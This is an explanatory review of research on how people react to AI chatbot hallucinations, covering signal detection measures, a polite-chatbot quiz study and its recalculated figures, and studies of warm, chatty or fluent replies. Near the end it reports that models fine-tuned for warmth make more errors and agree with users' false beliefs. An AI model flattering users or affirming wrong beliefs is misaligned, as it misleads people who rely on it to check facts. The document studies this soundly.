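# How users react to hallucinations from generative AI: the effects of politeness and of who is blamed for the error

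## What is a hallucination, and how are people's reactions to one measured?

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a generative AI system presents as fact. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent about luggage lost on a connecting flight. The chatbot names *Harlow v. Coastal Airways*, gives a year, a court and a page number, and summarizes the ruling. The citation looks right, but no court ever heard such a case. Lawyers have put citations like this into court filings. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving such citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

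How people respond to such errors is a question for psychology as much as for engineering. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, say that research on people's tendency to rely too much on fallible automation goes back nearly fifty years. Chatbots add conversation, so a system's replies can be curt or polite, stiff or chatty, and can include an apology or an excuse after a mistake. Experimenters vary the wording of these replies, including how polite they are, and observe what users do.

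The usual short definition of a hallucination is "plausible yet nonfactual content", which Cossio (2025) repeats in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*. The word comes from medicine, where it means perceiving something that isn't there, and some writers dislike the borrowing. Cossio also separates errors that contradict material the user supplied from errors that contradict the outside world. A lawyer can catch a false line in a contract summary by rereading the contract, but to discover that a case like *Harlow* is invented, she has to look it up elsewhere.

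### Why language models produce them, and how often

A language model, the kind of program behind these chatbots, writes by predicting the likeliest next word from patterns in its training text. Legal citations follow a very regular pattern, so a model can fill in plausible names and numbers whether or not the case exists. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes wider causes, including flawed training data, an opaque training process and weak checks on the output. The paper compares them to holes in stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which let a falsehood through when they line up. Letting the system search the web helps, but it can also bring in bad sources. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Vague questions also make hallucinations more likely, and none of these causes requires a person or the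 model to intend a deception.

Cossio also presents a formal argument, taken from the paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that no amount of training will eliminate hallucination. The argument treats the model as a computable function h, and the truth as a function f that assigns one correct output to every input s. The model hallucinates, in this sense, if at every stage of training i there is some input s for which h[i](s) ≠ f(s). The proof lists the model's successive training states, pairs each state with a different input, and defines f to differ from the state's output on that input, so every state is wrong on at least one input.

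This result is weaker for users than it sounds, because the proof guarantees only that the model will hallucinate for *some* f. It doesn't show that the model must hallucinate about luggage law, or how often it would. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a mismatch, just like a made-up case. A model that declined to answer more often would therefore still count as hallucinating, even though it would tell its users fewer falsehoods.

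Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it does not have the right answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, two OpenAI models released that November. This rate is not the share of all a model's answers that are false. For example, a model that had the right answer to 60 questions in 100 and guessed on 59% of the other 40 would give about 24 false answers.

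Artificial Analysis (2026) also made the current version of the test hard on purpose by removing questions that models had already mastered. Astra came second among all models for factual knowledge on the same test, so a model can score well on factual knowledge and still guess often. Models may differ enormously in how often they guess. Voss gives a rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which would mean only about two false answers per hundred questions, though the 4.2% figure is second-hand.

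Models do better on easy questions, but they still make mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat and on closely related versions of the question, their average fell to 85.8%. These figures don't measure how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, because the researchers started from questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. But the drop suggests that a user who gets one correct answer from a chatbot has learned less about its reliability than she may think.

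Older estimates of hallucination rates vary just as widely. Pak and colleagues cite figures from 8% to 52%, while Shao cites a rate of 0.6% for invented references on scientific topics with a settled consensus. It seems best to consider rates by the type of question the system was answering rather than look for a single number.

### Before the user notices, and after

Until the lawyer looks up *Harlow*, she has only the chatbot's reply to go on, so its tone might affect whether she believes it and whether she bothers to check. Once a colleague tells her that the case does not exist, the chatbot's wording might instead affect whether she forgives the error, whether she keeps using the system, and how carefully she uses it.

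To study the stage before users discover an error, researchers mix true answers with false ones and record which ones people accept. To study the stage after discovery, they typically show everyone the same error, vary what the chatbot says next, and compare trust ratings or later use of the chatbot. A result from one stage may not apply to the other. For example, a warm manner could make the lawyer more likely to accept a false answer, and later make her more receptive to the apology. The stages also repeat, so if an apology restores her trust, she is less wary of the next answer even though the system is no more accurate.

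### Trust, reliance and sensitivity

In this research, trust means a person's stated belief that the system is dependable, usually recorded by questionnaire. Pak and colleagues, for instance, asked for a rating on a ten-step scale after every answer. Reliance means acting on an answer, whether or not the person says they trust it. Trust and reliance often differ. A lawyer with a deadline in an hour may rate the chatbot three out of ten and still paste in its citation, while a colleague who rates it nine may check every case out of habit. Sensitivity is how well a person tells true answers from false ones.

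A careful designer wants calibrated trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not, rather than as much trust as possible. Politeness can interfere with this calibration. In a 2004 flight-simulator study by Parasuraman and Miller, which Pak and colleagues recount, participants trusted polite but unreliable automation about as much as rude but reliable automation. High reliability also carries a risk, because people depend more on a better system and its rare failures then do more damage. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

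A design could raise trust and also make people worse at catching errors. For example, a warmer, more fluent chatbot voice may make every answer feel more credible, including *Harlow*. Because the voice is the same for true and false answers, it doesn't help people tell them apart. People would then accept more false answers, even if they were no worse at telling true from false. If the voice also made checking feel unnecessary, they would become worse at telling the difference. Shao suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone may work this way, but says the idea still needs testing.

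A trust questionnaire would not be enough to measure how people react to a hallucination. In a quiz experiment with a polite chatbot, Pak and colleagues found a difference in how well people caught errors but no reliable difference in trust.

### Separating sharp judgement from general caution

Someone who rejects everything a chatbot produces will never accept a hallucination, but will also reject every true answer. Signal detection theory therefore distinguishes between how well a person can tell true answers from false ones and how readily they accept answers in general. It uses the hit rate H, which is the share of true answers the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of false answers they accept.

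The model behind the method is simple. Every answer strikes the person as more or less credible. True answers strike her as more credible on average, but both sorts vary, in two overlapping bell curves of equal width. She accepts whatever falls above some cut-off. Two formulas then recover the shape of her judgement from H and F:

- Sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

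Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is d'. When d' is zero, the person cannot tell true from false. The position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves is c. A negative c means she accepts readily, and a positive c means she is cautious.

In an invented example, the lawyer judges twenty answers from a plain-spoken chatbot, ten true and ten false. She accepts eight of the true ones and three of the false ones, so H = 0.8 and F = 0.3, which gives z(H) = 0.842 and z(F) = −0.524. Her sensitivity is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37, and her bias is −(0.842 − 0.524)/2 = −0.16, which means she leans slightly towards accepting answers. She then does the same task with two other versions of the chatbot.

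| Version of the chatbot | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Sensitivity d' | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Plain, with a warning | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Warm and fluent | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.03 | −0.77 |

The warning made her more cautious but no better at telling true answers from false ones, since she rejected one more of each. The warm voice made her more willing to accept answers and worse at telling true from false. She might well give the warm voice the highest trust rating of the three.

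A lean towards accepting answers can reduce the total number of mistakes when most answers are true, which the even split between true and false answers hides. Suppose that only 50 answers in 1,000 are false and that her rates stay the same. With the plain version she accepts 15 false answers and rejects 190 true ones, a total of 205 mistakes. With the warm version she accepts 30 false answers and rejects 95 true ones, a total of 125. But rejecting a real case only takes her a few minutes in a legal database, whereas filing an invented one can do her much more harm. Voss mentions a sanctions order of over $110,000 against attorneys who submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

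Several things limit how far these measures can be trusted. With only ten answers of each sort, a single response can change the results considerably. One more false answer accepted in the plain condition would lower d' from 1.37 to 1.09. If someone accepts all ten true answers, z(H) is infinite, and researchers have to adjust the proportion slightly (to 0.95, say) before calculating the measures. The calculation also assumes bell curves. When their data did not fit this assumption, Pak and colleagues used A' and B'', which do not require it. A' runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect discrimination), and B'' runs from −1 (very ready acceptance) to +1 (great caution). Finally, a person may agree with a correct answer because she already knew it, in which case her hit rate partly reflects her own knowledge rather than her view of the chatbot.

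### Face and blame

The standard account of politeness comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987). They start from "face", the public self-image that people want to keep up. It has two sides, a wish for others' approval and a wish to be free of their interference. Criticism, correction and orders threaten face. Speakers use politeness to soften the threat, and a greater threat needs more softening. Brown and Levinson wrote the weight of a threat as a sum, W = D + P + R, where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in their culture.

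A politeness marker is a phrase, such as "with respect", that softens a statement. Chatbots mostly don't use them, and Pak and colleagues argue that a neutral answer that ignores the listener's face may seem impolite even if nothing in it is rude. A conversational tone isn't necessarily polite either. For example, "Ha, easy one!" is chatty but slightly insulting to someone who had to ask. It is less clear how Brown and Levinson's theory applies when the chatbot is wrong, because they hold that an apology damages the speaker's own face, and a chatbot presumably has none to lose.

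Attribution theory deals with how people explain what happens. Fritz Heider, the psychologist who laid its foundations in the 1950s, distinguished causes inside a person, such as ability or effort, from causes in the situation. When a chatbot makes an error, an internal attribution is a statement that the system itself was at fault, and an external attribution is a statement that the cause was something else, such as an ambiguous question, outdated data or the developers. Blaming the question also threatens the user's face, or public self-image.

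Bernard Weiner later added, among other things, whether a cause is likely to last, since a lasting cause gives people reason to expect the same failure again. The effect of admitting fault is therefore hard to predict. An admission may sound honest, but it also places the problem in the system that the user is about to consult again. Blaming an external cause protects the system's reputation for competence but may sound like an excuse.

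The user may disagree with the chatbot about what caused the error, and she has little reason to defer to its explanation. Shao points out that these models are so opaque that even specialists struggle to trace an error to its source. The chatbot produces its explanation through the same word-by-word prediction that produced the made-up case *Harlow v. Coastal Airways*, so "my data were out of date" may be a second hallucination.

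## Does a polite tone help people spot false answers?

Research on polite machines began well before chatbots were common. In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) tested 16 people, some of them pilots, in a flight simulation. The participants steered with a joystick, managed fuel and diagnosed engine faults with advice from a computer. The advice was correct for 6 out of 10 faults in one condition and 8 out of 10 in another.

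The polite version gave a five-second warning before offering advice, stayed silent if participants were already making the right check, and waited for them to finish one check before prompting the next. The rude version interrupted without warning and hurried them along. Participants diagnosed more faults correctly with the polite version and trusted it more. They did almost as well with polite automation that was right 60% of the time as with rude automation that was right 80% of the time.

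The experiment varied politeness through timing and did not compare courteous phrases with blunt ones, though later studies cite it as evidence about politeness in general. With only 16 people, the lack of a significant difference between two conditions is weak evidence that they were equal, and Parasuraman and Miller call the results preliminary. They also checked whether any interruption would have done the same harm, by giving four more people vague reminders instead of specific nagging. These intrusive reminders had no significant effect, but a sample of four was unlikely to show one.

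Guyton, Pak and Rovira (2023), in *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, found that bad manners from automation made people rely on it more, and with the most capable automation this improved their performance. The bad manners also increased their workload and made them less confident in themselves.

Guyton's (2021) master's thesis, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. It reports results from 204 students who had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer on a map, or the closest friendly and enemy units in a military version. The automation either listed the possible pairs in random order or, in a more advanced condition, ranked them so that a student could take the top one. After each attempt, students got polite or rude feedback. For a mistake, the polite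 feedback was an apology and encouragement, while the rude feedback was a message in red such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare". With the ranked list, students who got rude feedback were right 73.6% of the time, against 71.1% for those who got polite feedback. With the unsorted list, the difference was not significant.

Guyton, Pak and Rovira suggest that rudeness makes people doubt themselves and rely on the machine, which helps when the machine is usually right. The thesis offers some support for this, since students who got rude feedback reported relying more on the ranked list and were less confident that they could manage without the automation. Still, the two results conflict less than they seem to, because one experiment varied when a computer interrupted and the other varied whether it blamed people for their mistakes. Neither varied the wording of the advice itself.

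Pak and colleagues varied the chatbot's politeness. They reasoned that if a plain chatbot answer seems mildly rude, and rudeness makes people rely on a machine, then adding politeness markers should make people rely on it less and so accept fewer hallucinations. They expected politeness to change response bias but not sensitivity.

### The quiz experiment

Pak and colleagues recruited 196 students, 71 from Clemson University and 125 from the military academy at West Point. Each took a 30-question multiple-choice quiz at about the level of a final-year college course. Seventy-six students worked alone, 68 had help from a neutral chatbot, and 52 had help from a polite one.

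The chatbot was simulated. Students pressed a button to submit a pre-typed question, and a prewritten reply appeared one word at a time. They rated the chatbot and then picked one of four answers. The reply was correct on 21 questions and a hallucination on nine, chosen at random, and one of the four options always matched the hallucination. After each question, the screen briefly showed whether the student had been right. Students could therefore learn early that the chatbot made mistakes, so the experiment mostly measures how people judge a system they have reason to think is fallible.

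The researchers produced the replies with commercial chatbots, such as Claude and ChatGPT, in December 2023 and January 2024. To get hallucinations, they asked for wrong but plausible answers. They then had a chatbot rephrase every reply with politeness markers.

One question was who designed Hearst Castle, an estate on the California coast. The correct answer is the architect Julia Morgan. The neutral hallucination credits a "little-known Italian immigrant" called Giancarlo Fabbroni, who supposedly drew up the plans in secret and died penniless. The polite true reply opens with "With respect, Julia Morgan" and then reads like an encyclopedia entry. The polite hallucination puts "With respect" before a sentence about Fabbroni working nights and weekends, and ends by saying that his forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry".

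The students who worked alone got 39% of the questions right. The main results for the other two groups were as follows.

| Group mean, as published | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | 0.68 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Hits | 0.64 | 0.62 | No |
| False alarms | 0.25 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Sensitivity, A' | 0.79 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Response bias, B'' | 0.10 | 0.20 | Yes |
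| Trust, on a ten-step scale | 6.03 | 5.69 | No |
| Mental workload | 3.75 | 4.71 | Yes |

On these figures, students with the polite chatbot were slightly better at telling true answers from false ones and somewhat more cautious about accepting answers. Pak and colleagues call the effects modest. Their model, which included tone and campus, accounted for about 8% of the variation between students in sensitivity and 12% in bias.

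How much people trusted the chatbot was a poor indicator of how well they spotted its errors. The West Point cadets rated their trust about three-quarters of a point lower than the Clemson students did, but they were not reliably better at spotting errors.

### How many hallucinations did people accept?

The quiz scores do not fit the apparent meaning of the 0.25 false-alarm rate, which is that students with the neutral chatbot accepted a quarter of its hallucinations. An acceptance rate that low would be fairly reassuring.

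If 0.62 were the share of the 21 true replies that students in the polite group accepted, they would have got about 13.0 of those questions right. If 0.20 were the share of the nine hallucinations they accepted, they would have rejected 7.2. Even if they chose the correct answer every time they rejected a hallucination, their total would be 20.2 out of 30, or 0.67, which is below the published score of 0.69. Rounding is too small to explain the gap. It is also hard to believe that students who would score about 0.39 unaided could always choose correctly after rejecting a hallucination.

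The numbers fit if both rates are shares of all 30 questions, which is how the paper literally defines them. On this reading, the neutral group accepted 0.64 × 30 = 19.2 of the 21 true replies and 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 of the nine hallucinations. The polite group accepted 18.6 true replies and six hallucinations, so both groups accepted most of the hallucinations they saw.

This changes the two signal detection measures as well. For a hit rate H that is at least as high as the false-alarm rate F, their formulas are:

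- Sensitivity: A' = 1/2 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]
- Response bias: B'' = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

A' is roughly the chance that a person shown one true and one false answer side by side would pick the true one. Putting the published rates directly into these formulas gives 0.78 and 0.80 for A', and 0.10 and 0.19 for B''. These almost exactly match the published values, so Pak and colleagues appear to have used rates calculated as shares of all 30 questions, although the formulas require shares of each kind of reply.

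The next table corrects for this. It is recalculated from the rounded group means and does not appear in the paper. It also gives d' and c, the versions of the two measures that assume bell curves.

| Recalculated from group means | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 91% | 89% |
| Hallucinations accepted | 83% | 67% |
| Sensitivity, A' | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.40 | 0.77 |
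| Response bias, B'' | −0.28 | −0.37 |
| Response bias, c | −1.17 | −0.82 |

The polite chatbot helped students more than the paper suggests. The gap in A' grows from 0.01 to about 0.08, and d' nearly doubles. But students did much worse with the neutral chatbot than the paper suggests, and were not far above chance at telling true replies from false ones. Even with the polite chatbot, they believed two in three hallucinations.

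The results for bias are less clear. The published B'' values are positive, which would mean both groups were cautious. After the correction, every bias figure is negative, so both groups leaned towards accepting what they read. The polite group was more cautious than the neutral group when measured by c, but less cautious when measured by B''.

B'' and c disagree because B'' depends on F(1 − F), which is largest when F, the share of hallucinations accepted, is one-half. The neutral group accepted 83% of hallucinations and the polite group 67%. The lower rate is closer to one-half, so F(1 − F) rises from 0.14 to 0.22 and B'' becomes more negative. A drop in false alarms can therefore shift B'' toward greater readiness to accept. A simple count seems more informative here. The neutral group accepted about 26.7 of the 30 replies and the polite group about 24.6, so the polite group was more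 cautious in the ordinary sense, which agrees with c.

But caution alone doesn't explain the result. If the polite group had become warier but kept the neutral group's d' of 0.40, accepting 67% of hallucinations would have meant accepting about 80% of true answers. The group actually accepted 89% of true answers.

The recalculation also helps explain why the quiz scores barely differed. Students with the polite chatbot rejected about 1.5 more hallucinations than the others, but after rejecting one they still had to choose from three options. They also rejected about 0.6 more true answers. The net gain was roughly a third of a question.

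The difference in false alarms was highly significant in the original analysis and remains so, because dividing every student's count by nine instead of 30 does not affect the test. The new values of A', B'', d' and c are less certain because they were computed from averages. Calculating the values for each student and then averaging them would give somewhat different results, particularly if some students accepted all nine hallucinations. Someone with the original data could calculate these values quickly. The paper has since appeared in the journal *Ergonomics*, and Pak and colleagues draw the same conclusions about sensitivity and bias in the abstract they posted for it. The paper's public repository record shows no correction.

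### Why might the polite wording have helped?

Pak and colleagues think the polite replies made students pay more attention. Their evidence is that the polite group rated the quiz as more mentally demanding on the workload questionnaire. Greater attention would explain the results quite well, since students who read more closely should reject more false answers without rejecting many more true ones.

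The evidence for this is weak, however. Students rated their workload only once, at the end, so we can't tell from the ratings whether extra effort led them to catch errors or whether doubting the chatbot made the quiz feel harder. Awkward prose could also have felt demanding without making anyone more careful. And the two groups differed significantly on only one of the five workload scales, mental demand.

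A rough calculation suggests that something in the replies made the polite group more suspicious. Students without a chatbot scored 39% on four-option questions. If they either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 19% of the answers, which would be 1.7 of the nine questions with hallucinations. The neutral group rejected 1.5 hallucinations, about as many as it would have recognized from its own knowledge, while the polite group rejected three. Real knowledge is rarely all or nothing, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

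Novelty might explain the effect. Students used to plain, machine-like answers may have paid closer attention to a chatbot that said "with respect". Pak and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that two politeness markers per answer would not have seemed very novel. Later evidence mildly supports them. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), which compared styles of chatbot feedback, some participants found a polite chatbot unsurprising, and others said that it seemed to follow a script. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) summarizes work by Cox and colleagues, apparently the same study, as finding that politeness surprised users the least. But these users were not checking facts, and by 2026 people had had more time to get used to courteous chatbots. The published analysis pools all 30 quiz questions. Comparing the first ten with the last ten would be a better test, because a novelty effect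 should fade.

Stilted wording seems at least as plausible an explanation. People normally say "with respect" before disagreeing, but "With respect, Julia Morgan designed Hearst Castle" answers a question, and there is nothing to disagree with. A student might conclude that the system was malfunctioning and check its answer more carefully. The effect on the student would still be real, but it would come from clumsy wording, and more naturally worded politeness might not produce it.

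Another, more specific problem with the Hearst Castle replies is that the polite hallucination ends with the remark about further inquiry, which a reader could easily take as a sign that the matter is unsettled. The polite true reply has no such remark. The transcript in the paper's appendix shows that Claude's first, longer draft of that reply closed by saying there was more to uncover about the castle, but Claude dropped the line when the researchers asked for something shorter. When they then asked which politeness markers the text contained, Claude listed two, including one from the deleted line.

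In this example, only the false answer carried a hint of doubt. A student who acted on that hint would have shown better sensitivity for a reason that has little to do with politeness. This is only one question out of 30, and the other polite replies may have been more evenly matched, but it shows that asking a chatbot to check its own wording is a weak test. Pak and colleagues do not report asking human readers whether the replies seemed polite, whereas Guyton first tested the polite and rude feedback on 13 people.

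The replies' formality and length changed along with their politeness. The sample instruction for the polite Hearst Castle replies also asked for text that was "less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry", which made them more formal. Polite true replies averaged 74 words against 66 for neutral ones, and polite hallucinations averaged 75 words against 65. Any of these three differences could have slowed students down.

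An experiment could separate these explanations fairly easily by adding a third chatbot whose replies were as formal, long and awkward as the polite ones but contained no politeness markers. If students caught as many hallucinations with that chatbot as with the polite one, politeness would not be the cause. It would also help to have people write the polite versions and to make sure true and false replies expressed the same amount of doubt.

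### Have later experiments found the same thing?

Nobody appears to have repeated the quiz experiment with the same kind of polite text. The closest later test varied warmth rather than politeness, and had the opposite result. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. For example, it might say that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognize themselves in a mirror, when the right answer was bottlenose dolphins. In half the design, the chatbot used a neutral style. In the other half, it gave the same answers with emojis and emotional language, and opened with "Amazing question!"

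When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one, with an estimated effect of roughly double the odds. Someone who accepted a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot half the time would accept it from the warm one about two-thirds of the time. The estimate for correct answers was nearly as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). These similar increases suggest a change in response bias, meaning that people became readier to accept whatever the chatbot told them. The polite chatbot in the quiz experiment seems to have had a different effect, since it reduced acceptance of false answers far more than of true ones.

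These findings are compatible because "With respect" creates some distance between speaker and listener, while "Amazing question!" is meant to remove it. The comparison suggests that "nice" is too broad a category to predict whether people will catch errors.

Yazan and colleagues also let people search the web and tracked which pages they opened. Eighty-two participants consulted a non-AI website for every question, and 63 never consulted one. The chatbot's warmth did not reliably predict who checked, but people's general trust in chatbots did. Students taking the quiz couldn't look anything up, so its results can't show whether politeness would lead anyone to verify an answer, which is the safest way to catch a convincing hallucination.

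The newer experiment also casts some doubt on the reasoning behind the older one. Pak and colleagues based their prediction on the idea that readers may find a plain chatbot answer slightly impolite. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants gave a neutral chatbot, which had no instructions about style, an average warmth rating of 4.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.66 for the warm version. A reader could still find a friendly chatbot presumptuous, but people who find the default style fairly warm may not feel slighted by it, and politeness markers would then have less impoliteness to offset.

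## Do friendly or fluent answers make errors easier to believe?

Friendliness, politeness and fluency are separate qualities in a chatbot's answer. Suppose the lawyer asks again about lost luggage, and the chatbot again invents *Harlow v. Coastal Airways*. A polite answer might begin "With respect, the leading case is *Harlow*." A conversational answer might greet her and refer to the connecting flight she mentioned earlier, while a warm one might say the case sounds stressful. A fluent answer would explain the ruling in a smooth, well-organized paragraph, and a curt one would give only the case's name and year.

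Experiments have mostly found that chatty, warm or fluent language makes false answers easier to believe. Pak and colleagues found the opposite for politeness markers.

### A chatty health assistant

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational chatbot leads people to trust misinformation. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

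The assistant, Aida, followed a script. *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, describes its two versions. The highly conversational version remembered details from the start of the chat, added greetings and small talk, and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The other version did none of this. The false claims stayed on screen for about eight seconds.

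People trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar argue that this is because Aida's chattiness made people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic". This is a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions.

People also make a positive assumption about machines, that they are more accurate and objective than humans. Век reports that chattiness did not strengthen this assumption. Participants came to see Aida as less robotic, but not as more accurate. Seeming less robotic seems a poor basis for trust, since whether a machine can detect emotions has no bearing on whether ginger cures cancer.

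The evidence for the first step of this explanation is stronger than for the second. Liao and Sundar assigned the chatty and plain versions at random, so the difference in how robotic Aida seemed was probably due to the style. They didn't randomly assign beliefs about machines, so a participant who liked Aida might have rated it both less robotic and more trustworthy without one judgement causing the other. A better test would change the belief directly, for example by showing some people evidence that Aida reads emotions well, while keeping its style the same.

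It is also unclear which feature caused the effect. Remembering what someone said earlier suggests competence as well as friendliness, and displaying a reply letter by letter doesn't change its wording. In Pak and colleagues' experiment, both the polite and the neutral replies appeared one word at a time, so the display could not explain their result.

A larger limitation is that Aida gave everyone false information. Without true answers for comparison, the experiment can't show whether chattiness made people worse at telling true from false or just readier to believe everything. As a hypothetical example, suppose chattiness raised acceptance of false claims from 40% to 50%. If it also raised acceptance of true claims from 80% to 86%, sensitivity (d') would stay at about 1.1, and only response bias would change. If acceptance of true claims stayed at 80%, sensitivity would fall to 0.84. Either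 result would be worrying in a health assistant, but a general readiness to believe does less harm when most of the answers are true.

### What happened when people checked

Liao and Sundar also divided participants into four groups by how they could verify Aida's information. One group had no way to verify it, one saw only a cue, one had to click a button to check it before going on, and one could click the button or skip it. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, but Век describes it as a "check this information" button that didn't work.

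People who saw the verification cue trusted Aida about as much as people who had no verification option. Trust fell only among those who clicked to check. They found the information less credible, which was associated with lower trust in Aida. In the group that could choose whether to check, 61 of 122 people clicked.

The result for people who chose to click the button is hard to interpret, because someone who already doubts that ginger beats chemotherapy has more reason to click. Suppose clicking had no effect on trust, and half of the 122 people would have rated their trust at 5 and the other half at 3. If only the less trusting half clicked, their average would be two points lower than the other half's, and checking would seem to have lowered trust.

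People do seem to self-select in this way, since the less trusting participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment were more likely to check.

The group that had to click gives much better evidence, because it included people who would otherwise have skipped the check. Comparing this whole group with the group that had no button gives the effect of requiring the check. Comparing everyone offered the optional button, including those who ignored it, with the no-button group gives the effect of offering the button.

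These two comparisons could also show who benefits most from checking. Suppose that compulsory checking lowered the false claim's credibility by 1.0 point on average, and that offering the button lowered it by 0.3. Only half of those offered the button used it, so checking must have lowered credibility by 0.6 points among those who did. For the compulsory group to average 1.0, the effect must be 1.4 points among people who would have skipped checking, so in this invented example they benefit more from it. The calculation assumes that an unused button has no effect and that compulsory checking works the same way as voluntary checking. The second assumption may be false if the requirement itself makes people suspicious.

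Liao and Sundar tested the button only on false information, which is one of the study's limitations. Even the compulsory check has therefore only shown that people can lose trust in a system that is wrong. The study did not test whether checking a true answer restores trust, which matters because a useful check should help people tell true answers from false ones.

Checking is also harder outside an experiment like Liao and Sundar's, where participants had a button made for the purpose. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, people who consulted more AI sources were somewhat more accurate, but people who opened more non-AI web pages were not. This doesn't show that web searches are useless in general, because the researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results. Someone who searched could find pages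 that appeared to confirm the chatbot's mistake.

### Fluent and wrong, or curt and right

An answer can sound authoritative without greetings or small talk. According to *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a research news page from Radboud University, communication scientists at the university found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

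This resembles Parasuraman and Miller's finding that people trusted polite, unreliable automation about as much as rude, reliable automation. In both cases style seems to have made up for errors, but the fluent, wrong chatbot would also match the curt, correct one if users noticed none of the errors and didn't care about fluency. The university's headline, that fluent language "makes" the hallucinating chatbot as credible, implies that fluency made up for the errors. Ratings of a fluent, correct chatbot and a curt, wrong one would separate these explanations.

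In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who said they were more familiar with a question's topic agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often and got fewer of those questions right. This may be because a plausible error fits what a half-informed person already believes. People who say they are familiar with a topic may not know it well, however, so an expert might do better.

Some less direct evidence suggests that people use fluency as a stand-in for accuracy. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked people to evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features, and well-written wrong answers passed as credible. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds,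 so it is hard to tell how much of this shift came from harder tasks. They also did not compare fluent and curt versions of the same answer, so their study supports the Radboud result only indirectly.

The Radboud result is also about ratings, and a chatbot's rating does not show how many of its errors a user believed. A user could notice two mistakes and still rate the chatbot highly because the rest was good.

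### Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate

Liao and Sundar changed Aida's style but kept its claims the same. Developers who make a real chatbot warmer may also change how often it is wrong. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested this possibility on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama.

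They collected 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote each chatbot reply to be warmer while keeping its content. They then trained the models further (fine-tuned them) on the rewritten replies. They confirmed that the models had become warmer using a measure based on whether text is more likely to follow "The friend said" or "The stranger said". Finally, they compared the warm models with the originals on questions that have checkable answers.

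The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.43 percentage points on average. Errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase for every task was below nine.

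The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and to 11 points when they stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users sycophancy. It is a particular problem for people who ask a chatbot to check a belief, because a warm model is most likely to fail when the belief is wrong.

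Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations. Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so they trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so further training alone doesn't seem to explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on general knowledge. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 6.99 points.

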